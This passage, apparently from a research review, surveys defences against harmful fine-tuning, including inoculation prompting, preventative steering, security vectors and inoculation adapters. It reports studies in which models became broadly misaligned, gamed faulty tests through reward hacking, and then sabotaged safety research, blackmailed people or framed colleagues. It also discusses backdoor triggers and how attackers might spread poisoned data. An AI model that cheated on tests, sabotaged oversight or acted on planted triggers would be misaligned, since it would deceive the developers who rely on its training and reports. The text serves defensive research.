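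A loss such as $1 - p_c$ might have stopped the gibberish backdoor, because each random token is extremely improbable and would produce almost no gradient. But at the start of pretraining every token is about that improbable, so the model would hardly learn language either. The loss is more practical in fine-tuning, where the model already predicts most text well. An attacker could respond by choosing behaviour that the model is already fairly likely to produce, or by adding examples that gradually make an unlikely behaviour more probable.

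Differential privacy could in principle limit the effect of a whole poisoning attack if all the poisoned documents counted as a single example. Developers can do this for documents with a known common source, such as one website or one contractor, by clipping their combined gradient, but not for documents that an attacker has spread across unrelated sites, unless they already know which ones belong together.

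## Lowering the error on harmful examples with a prompt

A filter or a cap limits what a model learns from an example it predicts badly. Inoculation prompting instead makes the example easier to predict by adding an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. The method depends on finding an instruction that makes the model produce the behaviour, which isn't always possible.

### Emergent misalignment

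Much of the interest in the method comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on code with undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

Tan and colleagues got the same effect from harmless training data, using answers that express unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not from answers that express popular tastes. To measure misalignment, they asked each model eight open-ended questions 100 times each. Another model graded each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and they counted answers below 50 as misaligned.

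Betley and colleagues also found that the models did not become broadly misaligned if the training prompts gave an educational reason for the insecure code. Tan and colleagues later showed that the models still learned to write insecure code, so the context in the prompt had changed how broadly the models generalized from the training.

### The procedure

Inoculation prompting is a training method based on this observation. The developer adds an instruction to each training prompt, requesting the unwanted trait, and leaves the responses unchanged. The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and afterwards uses it without the instruction.

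In Tan and colleagues' simplest test, the training data were maths questions with correct Spanish answers, all in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model both traits. A developer who wants only the capitals would add "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt.

Suppose that a question asks for the common word for H₂O and the training answer is "AGUA". With invented probabilities for four possible answers, the instruction might have this effect:

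| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Water" | 0.96 | 0.015 |
| Probability of "WATER" | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Probability of "Agua" | 0.015 | 0.96 |
| Probability of "AGUA" | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Total push towards Spanish | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Total push towards capitals | 0.975 | 0.975 |

The last two rows show the total amount by which the gradient raises the logits of the two Spanish answers and of the two capitalised ones. The instruction removes nearly all of the push towards Spanish and leaves the push towards capitals unchanged. The length of the error vector falls only from 1.38 to 1.37, because the model is still wrong about the capitals. An inoculation prompt can therefore greatly change the gradient's direction without making it much shorter.

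In a longer answer, the instruction matters most for the first few words. Once the answer contains some Spanish, the model predicts more Spanish with or without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues ran the test on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and evaluated the model on general chat prompts. The model trained with the Spanish instruction almost never answered in Spanish and still often used capitals, though less than after ordinary fine-tuning. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals.

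The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B gave similar results, but they depended on the test prompt. After training with the Spanish instruction, it answered in capitalised English 75% of the time when the test prompt asked it to be concise, and 35% of the time when the prompt only called it a helpful assistant. When trained with the capitals instruction instead, it answered in ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time under both prompts.

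The method also worked when the traits appeared in separate examples. After training on data where half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, GPT-4.1 answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction asking for Spanish, the model learned to answer in French.

Tan and colleagues suggest that a less surprising trait puts less pressure on the model to change broadly. If so, an instruction should work only when it leads the model to expect the trait, and it should work better the more it raises that expectation.

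### Which instructions work

For insecure code, the general instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and a specific description of code with subtle errors both greatly reduced emergent misalignment. A placebo worded almost the same as the specific description, but with no mention of errors, did not help. The general instruction also worked for the unusual tastes and for examples of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded).

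The models still learned the narrow behaviour. They kept writing insecure code without the instruction, perhaps because the instruction described malice in general rather than insecure code. On two tests of knowledge and reasoning, they did about as well as models given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

An instruction to be malicious seems unlikely to make the individual words of an answer expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorders easier to predict. Tan and colleagues propose that the model treats such answers as a sign of bad intent, and that the instruction already accounts for this intent. If so, the relevant surprise is about what kind of character gives these answers, and the loss on individual tokens may not measure it well.

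A test on subliminal learning fits the hypothesis less well. When Tan and colleagues repeated the owl experiment with GPT-4.1, training on the number sequences raised the share of answers naming owls from about 10% to 25%. Instructions to love owls and to hate owls both prevented this increase, but an instruction to love birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the preference.

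Inoculation prompts can also weaken backdoors. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 examples of insecure code, each with a trigger in the prompt, with 6,000 examples of secure code without one. They added the same instruction to every example, saying that the model was malicious only when the prompt contained an unusual token. This greatly reduced the trigger's effect, although the instruction neither named the trigger nor marked which examples contained it. A vaguer version, which mentioned only "an unusual behaviour" after an unusual token, also worked. A plain instruction to be malicious reduced the effect much less, perhaps because it didn't fit the secure half of the data.

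### Alice and Bob

These instructions all differ in wording as well as meaning. To separate the two, Tan and colleagues used training to give neutral sentences a meaning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the prompt said "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it said "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on German answers with one of several instructions and checked which language it used when the prompt said "You are Bob".

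When the instruction in the second stage was "You are a helpful assistant", the model switched to German even as Bob. When it was "You are Alice", the model kept speaking Spanish as Bob, just as it did when the instruction asked for German directly. But when Tan and colleagues skipped the first stage, "You are Alice" did not stop the German from spreading to Bob. The instruction and the German answers were the same in both cases, so the protection depended on what the model had already learned about Alice.

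This is good evidence that the model's expectations matter, but the first stage also taught the model to treat Alice and Bob differently, which alone might have helped confine the German answers to Alice. The results were also less clear in a variant where Alice stood for capitals and Bob for Spanish. "You are Bob" worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked less well than a direct instruction to use capitals.

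### How strongly the instruction elicits the trait

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the same method independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*. They tested whether instructions that bring out more of the unwanted behaviour before training protect better against it. The table gives the correlation for each of four tasks.

| Task | Model | Unwanted behaviour | Correlation |
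|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Mixtral Instruct | Returning the test's expected answer instead of solving the problem | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience | 0.90 |
| Finding greatest common divisors | Gemma 2B Instruct | Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 0.57 |
| Replying to Reddit posts | Qwen2 7B base | Harassment | 0.69 |

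The correlations support the hypothesis, but a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. Small changes in wording could have a large effect. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers much more than the same instruction with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but mostly did not reduce agreement with wrong answers.

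Wichers and colleagues also trained the Qwen2 base model on code. None of their four instructions made the untrained model cheat, but two worked so well that the model solved more problems after training than before, even though every training example was a cheat. This could mean that instructions don't need to elicit cheating to work, though counting cheats in sampled answers is a coarse measure. An instruction that raises the probability of a cheat from one in a million to one in ten thousand would lower the loss on that cheat by 4.6, but a few hundred samples would probably still contain no cheats.

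An appendix to the paper describes the method with a formula much like the delta rule. Let $T^*$ be the level of a trait that the training data reward, and $T_s$ the level that the untrained model shows with the instruction. After training, the trait's level without the instruction has changed by

$$\Delta T = k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

where $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose the data reward a brevity score of 90, and the untrained model scores 20 normally and 80 with an instruction to be brief. Ordinary training raises its score to 90. If $k$ is 0.9, inoculated training raises the normal score by only 0.9 × 10, to 29. An instruction that elicits more brevity than the data contain would make the model less brief than it was before.

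In tests with GPT-4.1 mini, $k$ was usually close to 1. The formula also helps explain a failure in which the training responses were both playful and empathetic, and an instruction to be playful prevented the model from learning either trait. Playful responses tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already raised both traits. The formula assumes that training continues until the model matches the data, and it describes whole traits, not the error on individual tokens.

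### Reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, the responses are fixed, so the instruction changes only how well the model predicts them. In reinforcement learning, the model normally writes its responses with the instruction in the prompt, so the instruction also affects which behaviour it tries.

Suppose a model can pass a set of faulty tests only by cheating, and GRPO compares eight responses at a time. If the model cheats in 1% of responses, only 8% of these groups contain a cheating response, and the rest produce no gradient from the reward. If an instruction that permits cheating raises the rate to 50%, nearly every group contains one, so the model learns to cheat much sooner. Each cheating response has a smaller effect once cheating is common. Its advantage is 2.65 if it is the only one in the group, but only 0.38 if seven of the eight responses cheat.

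Such a prompt is often meant to stop cheating from spreading into broader misalignment, even if the model still learns to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. An instruction that presented reward hacking as acceptable largely prevented this, and did so more reliably than the other remedies tested.

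Jose and Stastny repeated the test on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong. The prompt hinted at ways to cheat, and the models that learned to cheat did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training. Without further instructions, they also became more willing to blackmail people or frame a colleague. When an instruction said that reward hacking was aligned behaviour in this case, their misalignment scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

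Jose and Stastny gave the model the same message before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking more favourably and learned to cheat faster, but it became more misaligned than models that weren't trained on the documents. So making a behaviour more familiar to the model doesn't always contain its effects.

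Other results are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training instruction and almost never without it. But Jose and Stastny cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which the method had no measurable benefit against broader misalignment. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) cites a study by Wong and colleagues in which the method protected only partially against reward hacking.

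### General and specific instructions

Someone suggested using a general instruction, such as "get a high reward by any means", in the discussion under the joint announcement of the two 2025 papers. If this worked, developers could use the instruction throughout training without knowing how a model might cheat. A member of Wichers's team replied that general instructions had worked less well than specific ones in their supervised experiments, probably because current models can't work out from a general instruction what the training data will contain. Jose and Stastny cite later work by Jose which found that complex traits require specific instructions.

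General permission to cheat seems to work better in reinforcement learning than in supervised training, plausibly because the model writes its own responses. In supervised data, a response might pass the tests by cheating and also delete the log that would reveal it. "Please cheat on the tests" would make the cheating more predictable but not the deletion, so training could still teach the model to hide evidence. In reinforcement learning, a model that cheats after the same instruction probably does so because of it. The reward may then mostly teach the model to cheat when instructed, which matters less once the instruction is removed. This argument is weaker for cheats the model would have found without permission.

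The argument also suggests a drawback of recontextualization, a variant that *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* attributes to Azarbal and colleagues. The model writes its responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on them under a prompt that permits it. This avoids encouraging the model to explore cheating. But the model wrote any remaining cheats without the permissive prompt, so adding that prompt in training may not make those cheats much more predictable.

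According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Anthropic's risk reports describe how the company used inoculation prompting beyond research experiments, in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. This shows that Anthropic considered the method practical for large models, but not how much it affected their behaviour.

### When no instruction works

Developers can write an inoculation prompt only if they have some idea of the behaviour they want to prevent. The vague backdoor instruction shows that they don't always need the details, but they would at least have to suspect a backdoor.

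Real datasets also contain good examples. If the instruction asks for cheating and the response is honest, the instruction increases the error, and training may teach the model to ignore it. The instruction would then no longer lower the error on the cheating examples. However, Wichers and colleagues found that adding the instruction to every example still worked when half of the coding solutions were honest. On entirely clean data, it didn't significantly reduce performance on the tasks, though it made the Reddit model worse at following instructions in general. Their preliminary tests suggest that longer training can weaken the protection.

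Even a successful inoculation prompt may leave some of the behaviour in place. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), inoculated models still gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% for models that weren't inoculated. Some harmless-looking prompts raised the inoculated models' rate. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also found that other prompts could bring the behaviour back.

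Safety training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests may also make it refuse the inoculation prompt. The harmful response then remains improbable, so the prompt does little to reduce the error. This may be why the prompts in *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) often failed to elicit traits such as giving bad medical advice. Asking the model to play a "villainous and wicked advisor", the best of ten rephrasings, elicited more misalignment. Prompts had only a weak effect on some other traits, which a developer would have to produce by other means, such as a small set of extra weights.

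## Lowering the error with a removable vector, adapter or second model

Developers can also make harmful examples easier to predict by attaching a temporary component to the model. This can be a second model, a vector added to the activations, or a small set of extra weights. The component already predicts the unwanted part of the data. It stays fixed while training changes the permanent weights, and developers remove it afterward. If this works, the permanent weights learn the rest of the data but not the unwanted part.

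With the component attached, the gradient for the permanent weights $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta L = J_a^\top (p_a - y)$$

where the subscript $a$ marks quantities computed with the component in place. A good component brings $p_a$ closer to $y$ on harmful examples. But it also changes the Jacobian, so an update that suits the model with the component attached can have a different effect once the component is gone.

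### Debiasing with a second model

The design has a precursor in research on shortcuts. In the MNLI dataset, a model has to judge whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The second sentence often contradicts the first when it contains a word like "not", so a model can do well by looking for negations instead of comparing the sentences.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first trained a simple model that could use only the shortcut. They then froze it and trained the main model so that the two together predicted the label. This combination, a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1. That is the same as adding their logits, $m$ for the main model and $b$ for the biased one:

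$$p_a = \mathrm{softmax}(m + b), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = p_a - y$$

With two possible labels, combining the two models multiplies their odds. If the main model is undecided (odds of 1 to 1) and the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 (odds of 99 to 1), the combination also gives it 0.99. The probability missing from the correct label is then 0.01, instead of 0.5 for the main model alone, so the error vector is 50 times shorter.

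| Biased model's probability for the correct label | Missing probability if the main model gives 0.5 | Missing probability if the main model gives 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

In the last row, the biased model is confidently wrong, and the main model gets a large gradient even when its own prediction is good. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh et al., 2020) describes the same three cases.

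These exceptions keep the main model from learning the shortcut. Suppose that 90 of 100 sentence pairs with "not" are contradictions, and the biased model gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.9 for all of them. If the main model gives it a probability of 0.5, the 90 contradictions each push its logit up by 0.1 and the 10 exceptions each push it down by 0.9. Both totals are 9, so they cancel, and the main model can improve only by learning what distinguishes the exceptions. Without the biased model, each example would push the logit by 0.5, and the contradictions would outweigh the exceptions by 45 to 5.

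In one test, Clark and colleagues gave each MNLI example an extra token that matched the correct label 80% of the time. On test data with random tokens, a model trained the ordinary way reached 69.4% accuracy, and one trained with the product of experts reached 76.3%. A model trained with random tokens reached 78.9%.

The method can overcorrect. In another version of the test, a second token showed when the first was unreliable. The biased model was still confident on those examples, so the main model learned to subtract the biased model's prediction. It kept doing so after the biased model was removed, and assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label indicated by the first token, when an unbiased model would have assigned it a third. Letting the main model learn how much weight to give the biased model's prediction fixed this and raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%.

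That adjustable version also did much better on questions about pictures, where the typical answers in the training data were wrong in the test. It raised accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%, compared with 39.9% for the plain product. Adding a penalty that kept the main model from ignoring the biased one raised accuracy to 52.1%, but Clark and colleagues chose the penalty's strength using the test data.

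Sanh and colleagues showed that developers don't need to identify the shortcut. Their biased model was a small language model fine-tuned on the same data, with 4 million weights compared with the main model's 110 million. It picked up the shortcuts because it was too small to learn much else. The main model's accuracy rose from 26.7% to 56.4% on sentence pairs designed so that one of these shortcuts fails, while its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs fell from 84.5% to 81.4%. In a test with an artificial clue, the benefit shrank as the clue approached perfect reliability, because hardly any training examples contradicted it.

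### Unlearnable examples

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to stop companies from training on people's photographs without permission. They added noise to each image that made its label easy to predict. The noise changed each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for people to notice. To find the noise $\delta$, they alternated between training a network and adjusting the noise, with both steps lowering the same loss:

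$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

A new network trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise classified only 19.9% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.8% after training on clean images. When 80% of the training images had the noise, accuracy was 86.9%. Training on only the remaining clean images gave 84.3%, so the noisy images added just 2.6 percentage points.

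Huang and colleagues attributed this to the low error leaving the network nothing to learn from the image, but the network does learn to predict the label from the noise. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, found that a linear classifier could identify the label from the noise alone with 100% accuracy, even when every image had its own noise pattern. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) also found that networks learned the noise instead of the image content. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, random noise not optimised to lower the error also stopped the network from learning useful features after about 15 epochs, as long as all images of a class had the same noise.

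In a product of experts, the second model contains the shortcut, and developers later discard that model. But noise can't predict a label by itself, so a network trained with noise has to learn the shortcut in its permanent weights. Its low error during training is therefore partly a result of learning and doesn't show that the weights barely changed.

The protection has been only partly effective. In tests by Huang and colleagues, adversarial training, which alters each training image to make it harder to classify, brought the accuracy back to 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) introduced noise designed to withstand adversarial training, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues changed some training settings and found that models could still learn from the images. They also defeated noise that was the same for every image in a class by fitting a linear classifier to the images and removing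 the directions it used. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy* (2023) reports that gradually slowing learning during training, starting with the network's early layers, defeated all the leading protection methods of the time.

The original noise, however, hid the image content fairly well. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues kept the trained network but fitted a new last layer to 5,000 clean images, its accuracy was 39.6%, hardly better than the 36.0% for a network with random weights. Newer noise can still lower accuracy. In *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025), adding unlearnable images to a clean half of the training set reduced it from 91.2% to 69.7%.

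Published photographs have to withstand any training method that someone tries later. Developers protecting their own model from harmful data choose the training method, so these countermeasures matter less to them.

### Security vectors

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to harmful fine-tuning data. They started from the intuition behind the delta rule, that a small error produces a small gradient and therefore a small update. Since adding invisible noise to text is difficult, they added weights to the model instead.

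They began with LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a model that normally refuses harmful requests. They froze it and trained a LoRA, which they call a security vector, on 100 harmful questions and answers until the combined model gave harmful answers. But fine-tuning changes the model underneath, and the security vector has to keep working as it does. They therefore trained it further with an objective like the one for image noise, where $\theta_s$ stands for the security vector:

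$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\Big[\min_{\theta_s} L\big(f(X;\, \theta, \theta_s),\, Y\big)\Big]$$

For each step that changed the model, they took several steps to adapt the security vector. They then froze the finished vector $\theta_s^*$ and fine-tuned the model's own weights with the vector attached:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{fine-tuning}}\, L\big(f(X;\, \theta, \theta_s^*),\, Y\big)$$

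Finally, they switched the vector off and used the model with weights $\theta^*$ alone.

They tested the models on harmful requests and had GPT-3.5 rate each answer from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating, averaged over three sets of requests. This share was zero for the original model.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the security vector |
|---|---|---|
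| 10 harmful examples | 23% | 0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 47% | 0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 55% | 0% |
| 10 examples of absolute obedience | 60% | 0% |
| 100 fictional profiles | 4% | 0% |
| Profiles and 1,000 harmful examples | 54% | 0% |

The obedience examples taught the model to call itself an "absolutely obedient agent", or AOA, and to follow every instruction, but they contained nothing harmful. After training with the security vector, the model still called itself AOA but refused to explain how to shoplift. It also learned the fictional profiles perfectly, including the required answer format.

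The harmful data seems to have changed the weights even with the security vector. After 1,000 harmful examples, the model's score on school maths problems fell from 22.2% to 20.5% with the vector, and to 19.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned some other unforeseen behaviour from the data, or that too many training steps harmed its reasoning. There is also reason to expect the weights to change because they used Adafactor, which, like Adam, can restore much of the step's length when all the errors shrink together.

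The security vector also worked less well when fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate used to make the vector. A new vector made at the higher rate restored the protection. Developers therefore need to know roughly how far the later fine-tuning will move the weights. Most of the harmful fine-tuning examples came from the same collection as the 100 used to make the vector, though the two sets didn't overlap, so the tests provide little evidence about kinds of harm that the vector's examples don't cover.

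### Preventative steering

Chen and colleagues published a method in 2025 that needs no extra trained weights. Preventative steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning, which makes the model show the unwanted trait. *Inoculation Adapters* follows their procedure for building the vector, with an inoculation prompt as the starting point:

1. GPT-4.1 writes five pairs of instructions, each with one instruction that asks for the trait and one that asks for the opposite, along with 50 questions likely to bring the trait out.
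2. The model answers every question 10 times under each instruction, which gives 5,000 answers.
3. Another model scores the answers, and the procedure keeps pairs in which only the first answer shows the trait and both make sense.
4. At one chosen layer, the procedure averages the activations over the words of the remaining answers and subtracts the average for the opposite instruction from the average for the trait.

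The mean difference over the five pairs is the steering vector $v$. During fine-tuning, the software adds it at that layer for every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, this happens at layer 20. Of the two strengths compared, $\alpha = 5$ worked better than $\alpha = 1$.

As a simplified example, suppose that fitting the training answers requires a shift of 5 units in the trait's direction. If the vector supplies all 5, the weights don't need to add any. If it supplies 3, the weights learn the remaining 2 and keep them after the vector is removed. If it supplies 7, the weights learn a shift of −2, and the finished model shows less of the trait than it did originally. Because the vector is the same for every token, it can supply too much at some tokens and too little at others. Ordinary examples without the trait would also push the weights to counteract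 the vector, much as Clark and colleagues' main model learned to subtract the biased one.

### Inoculation adapters

An inoculation adapter has the same purpose as a security vector, but Riché and colleagues tested it on data in which the same answers show both a wanted and an unwanted trait. This is a harder test, because simply preventing the model from learning would block the wanted trait too.

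Developers first train a LoRA, the inoculation adapter, on examples that show only the unwanted trait. They then freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second LoRA, the task adapter, on the data with both traits. Finally, they discard the inoculation adapter and keep the task adapter. Unlike a security vector, the inoculation adapter gets no extra training to adjust it to changes in the model.

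In one experiment, Riché and colleagues used French translations of dangerous advice about extreme sports as the task data. They wanted the model to learn to speak French without learning emergent misalignment. They trained the inoculation adapter on none of the sports data, using instead 5,000 general chat examples whose answers another model had rewritten to be badly misaligned.

Two variants include a gate, a small trainable function that sets the strength of the adapter for each token. For an input $x$, the gated version scales the numbers that pass between the LoRA's two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$:

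$$g(x) = \sigma(Wx + b), \qquad \Delta(x) = B\,\big(g(x) \odot A x\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The gate starts at 0.5 and has a learning rate 30 times that of the task adapter, so training can adjust it before the task adapter has learned much. The gate can turn down the inoculation adapter on text where the unwanted trait doesn't help.

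The complementary-gated variant also multiplies the task adapter's inner numbers by $1 - g(x)$. If the gate is 0.9, the task adapter contributes a tenth of what it otherwise would, and its gradient for a given error is also a tenth as large. This variant therefore reduces learning in a second way, besides lowering the error.

Riché and colleagues used nine combinations of model and traits:

| Model | Wanted trait | Unwanted trait |
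|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stating confidence levels | Poetic style |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Academic references | Emergent misalignment from medical advice |
| OLMo 2 32B | Technical terms | Emergent misalignment from financial advice |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | All capitals |
| Qwen2.5 7B | French | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
| Qwen3 32B | Advertising products | Emergent misalignment from sports advice |
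| Llama 3.1 70B | French | Writing in a cipher |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All capitals | Hate speech |
| Gemma 2 27B, base model | All capitals | Sycophancy |

The adapters were compared with inoculation prompting, preventative steering and two methods that don't supply the trait. The first, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes during training the activation directions that represent the trait. The second, KL regularisation, penalises changes to the model's predictions on neutral text.

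On average, the plain adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly, but the models also learned less of the wanted trait than with prompting or steering. With the gated version, they learned about as much of the wanted trait as with steering and showed less of the unwanted one. The complementary-gated version preserved about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning and suppressed the unwanted trait about as well as steering. KL regularisation did worst overall.

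The confidence intervals for these averages are too wide to show how much better the adapters are than prompting or steering, and the results differed greatly between the nine cases. The intervals for the individual misalignment tests are probably too narrow, because they treat 480 answers to 48 questions as independent. However, the comparison favoured prompting and steering, because in each of the four misalignment cases Riché and colleagues took the best result from three prompts for those methods but used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

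In most of the nine cases, the loss at the start of task training was lower with the inoculation adapter than in ordinary fine-tuning, as it should be if the adapter works by lowering the error. A random adapter of the same size had about the same effect as no adapter, and one trained on an unrelated trait suppressed the unwanted trait much less than the inoculation adapter did. But the unrelated adapter still reduced both traits somewhat, perhaps because the model learned to show them only when that adapter was present.

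Riché and colleagues suggest a second reason for the protection. If the task adapter still learns some of the unwanted trait, what it learns may depend on the inoculation adapter and stop working when that adapter is removed. This would protect the model even where the error remained large.

### Traits that no prompt brings out

The last three cases in the table test traits that the models couldn't or wouldn't show when instructed to. In the cipher, the first letter of each word moves 7 places forward in the alphabet, the second 8, the third 9 and so on, so the French word "chat" becomes "jpjd". The Llama model couldn't write in the cipher when a prompt explained the rule, but it began to learn the cipher after ordinary fine-tuning on 50,000 encoded French answers.

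With each of the three kinds of inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, even though all the French in its training data was encoded. Inoculation prompting did not stop it from learning the cipher. This makes sense in terms of prediction error, because a trained adapter can make encoded text more predictable for a model that doesn't know the code, but a prompt can't.

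Prompting also failed with hate speech, which the Qwen model refused to produce, while the adapters suppressed it. The base model in the third case didn't reliably follow instructions, so Riché and colleagues first gave it a temporary adapter for following them. This was meant to ensure that the inoculation adapter would learn only sycophancy. Only the three adapter methods then reduced sycophancy, and they did so only partially. Steering worked in the other two cases, but its usual procedure for building the vector had rejected every pair of answers, so the researchers had to use the pairs with the largest difference in scores instead.

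### Unintended triggers

An inoculation prompt can leave the trait linked to similar prompts. A prompt can't trigger a removed adapter in the same way, because users can't reattach it. To test whether this helps, Riché and colleagues tried prompts that contradicted the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, used some of its keywords, or mentioned the topic of the training data. In three of the nine cases, they collected 1,920 answers per model for each prompt.

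After inoculation prompting, all four kinds of prompt brought back unwanted traits. The plain adapter showed no new triggers in any of the three cases. The gated version showed a few weak ones, and the complementary-gated version showed several clear ones, though weaker than those from inoculation prompting.

Riché and colleagues also had an AI auditor search for harmful responses in two of the cases. The auditor held 20 conversations with each model, and the researchers then tested every model on the most effective prompts from all the conversations. These prompts didn't produce significantly more misalignment in models trained with the plain or gated adapter than in the original model. The researchers call this weak evidence, since other triggers may exist. Models trained with any of the methods could still show the unwanted trait when directly asked to, possibly because fine-tuning weakens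 a model's refusals.

### What developers must know about the harm

The methods require different kinds of advance knowledge:

| Method | What developers need before training |
|---|---|
| Bias-only model | The shortcut, in a form that a simple model can use |
| Small model trained on the same data | Reason to think that a small model will learn the shortcut but not the task |
| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that brings out the behaviour |
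| Preventative steering | A description of the trait, and prompts that shift the model's activations towards it |
| Security vectors | About 100 examples of the behaviour |
| Inoculation adapters | Usually about 5,000 examples of the trait, 48,000 for the cipher |

The examples of a trait used to train an inoculation adapter don't have to resemble the data that developers worry about. Riché and colleagues found that an adapter trained on the task's own questions worked no better than one trained on a different collection. A developer could therefore train one adapter for a trait such as sycophancy and use it for many datasets without finding the sycophantic answers in each.

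But developers still have to know which trait to put in the adapter, so they can't use it against a backdoor that nobody suspects. The small model of Sanh and colleagues is the exception, because it might learn a planted trigger without anyone naming it. Networks often learn such triggers quickly. The small model would also pick up easy, useful patterns, which would weaken the main model's training signal for them. On sentence pairs where the shortcut gives the right answer, the accuracy of Sanh and colleagues' main model fell from 98.1% to 81.1%.

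## Whether lower error explains the protection

Making harmful examples easier to predict often protects a model, but that doesn't prove that the lower error causes the protection. There are at least three possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

According to the lower-error explanation, a prompt or vector that already accounts for the trait leaves less for the weights to learn. If so, adding the prompt or vector should lower the loss on the harmful examples, and prompts or vectors that lower it more should protect better.

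The direction explanation is that the defence changes which way training pushes the model. If a steering vector supplies more of the trait than the data contain, training would push against the trait, even if the total loss rises.

The context explanation is that the model learns the trait but shows it only when its input resembles the training input. If so, any fixed text might protect the model, wanted traits would disappear along with unwanted ones, and the trait would return when the training prompt was used again.

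### Loss and protection in the same models

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the loss under inoculation prompting and preventative steering, and how well each method protected the model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 "evil" examples, in which an assistant answers ordinary questions with advice on manipulating or hurting people. Another model scored each model's answers for malice from 0 to 100. The original model scored 0, and a model fine-tuned without a defence scored 91.7.

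Both methods protect better at stronger settings but also block harmless learning. To compare them fairly, Grant and colleagues made a copy of the data with every answer in capitals and looked for settings that still let the model learn about half of the capitalisation. They chose three prompts asking for malice, with one drawn at random for each example, and a steering strength of 2. The models then wrote 54.8% of their letters in capitals with the prompts and 50.8% with steering, compared with 99.4% without a defence.

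The table shows the average loss per token on the malicious answers before training, and the malice score after training. The scores for the neutral prompts and the random vector are calculated from the share of malice that remained.

| Added during training | Loss before training | Malice after training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.70 | 91.7 |
| Malicious prompts | 3.36 | 31.6 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.83 | about 87 |
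| "Evil" steering vector | 3.97 | 33.3 |
| Random vector of the same length | 3.94 | about 90 |

The prompts fit the lower-error explanation, but the steering vector doesn't, because it protected about as well as the prompts while raising the loss. Of the other strengths, only those up to 1 lowered the loss, and at 1 the malice score was still 63.3. At a strength of 9, the loss was higher than without steering and the malice score was 2.8.

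Even for the prompts, the loss fell by only 9%, from 3.70 to 3.36, while malice fell by about two thirds. That drop in loss raises the typical token probability from 2.5% to 3.5%. If every token had the typical probability, the missing probability (one minus the token's probability) would fall by only one percentage point. A uniformly 9% shorter gradient would also hardly slow the training, because Grant and colleagues used AdamW, which largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall scale.

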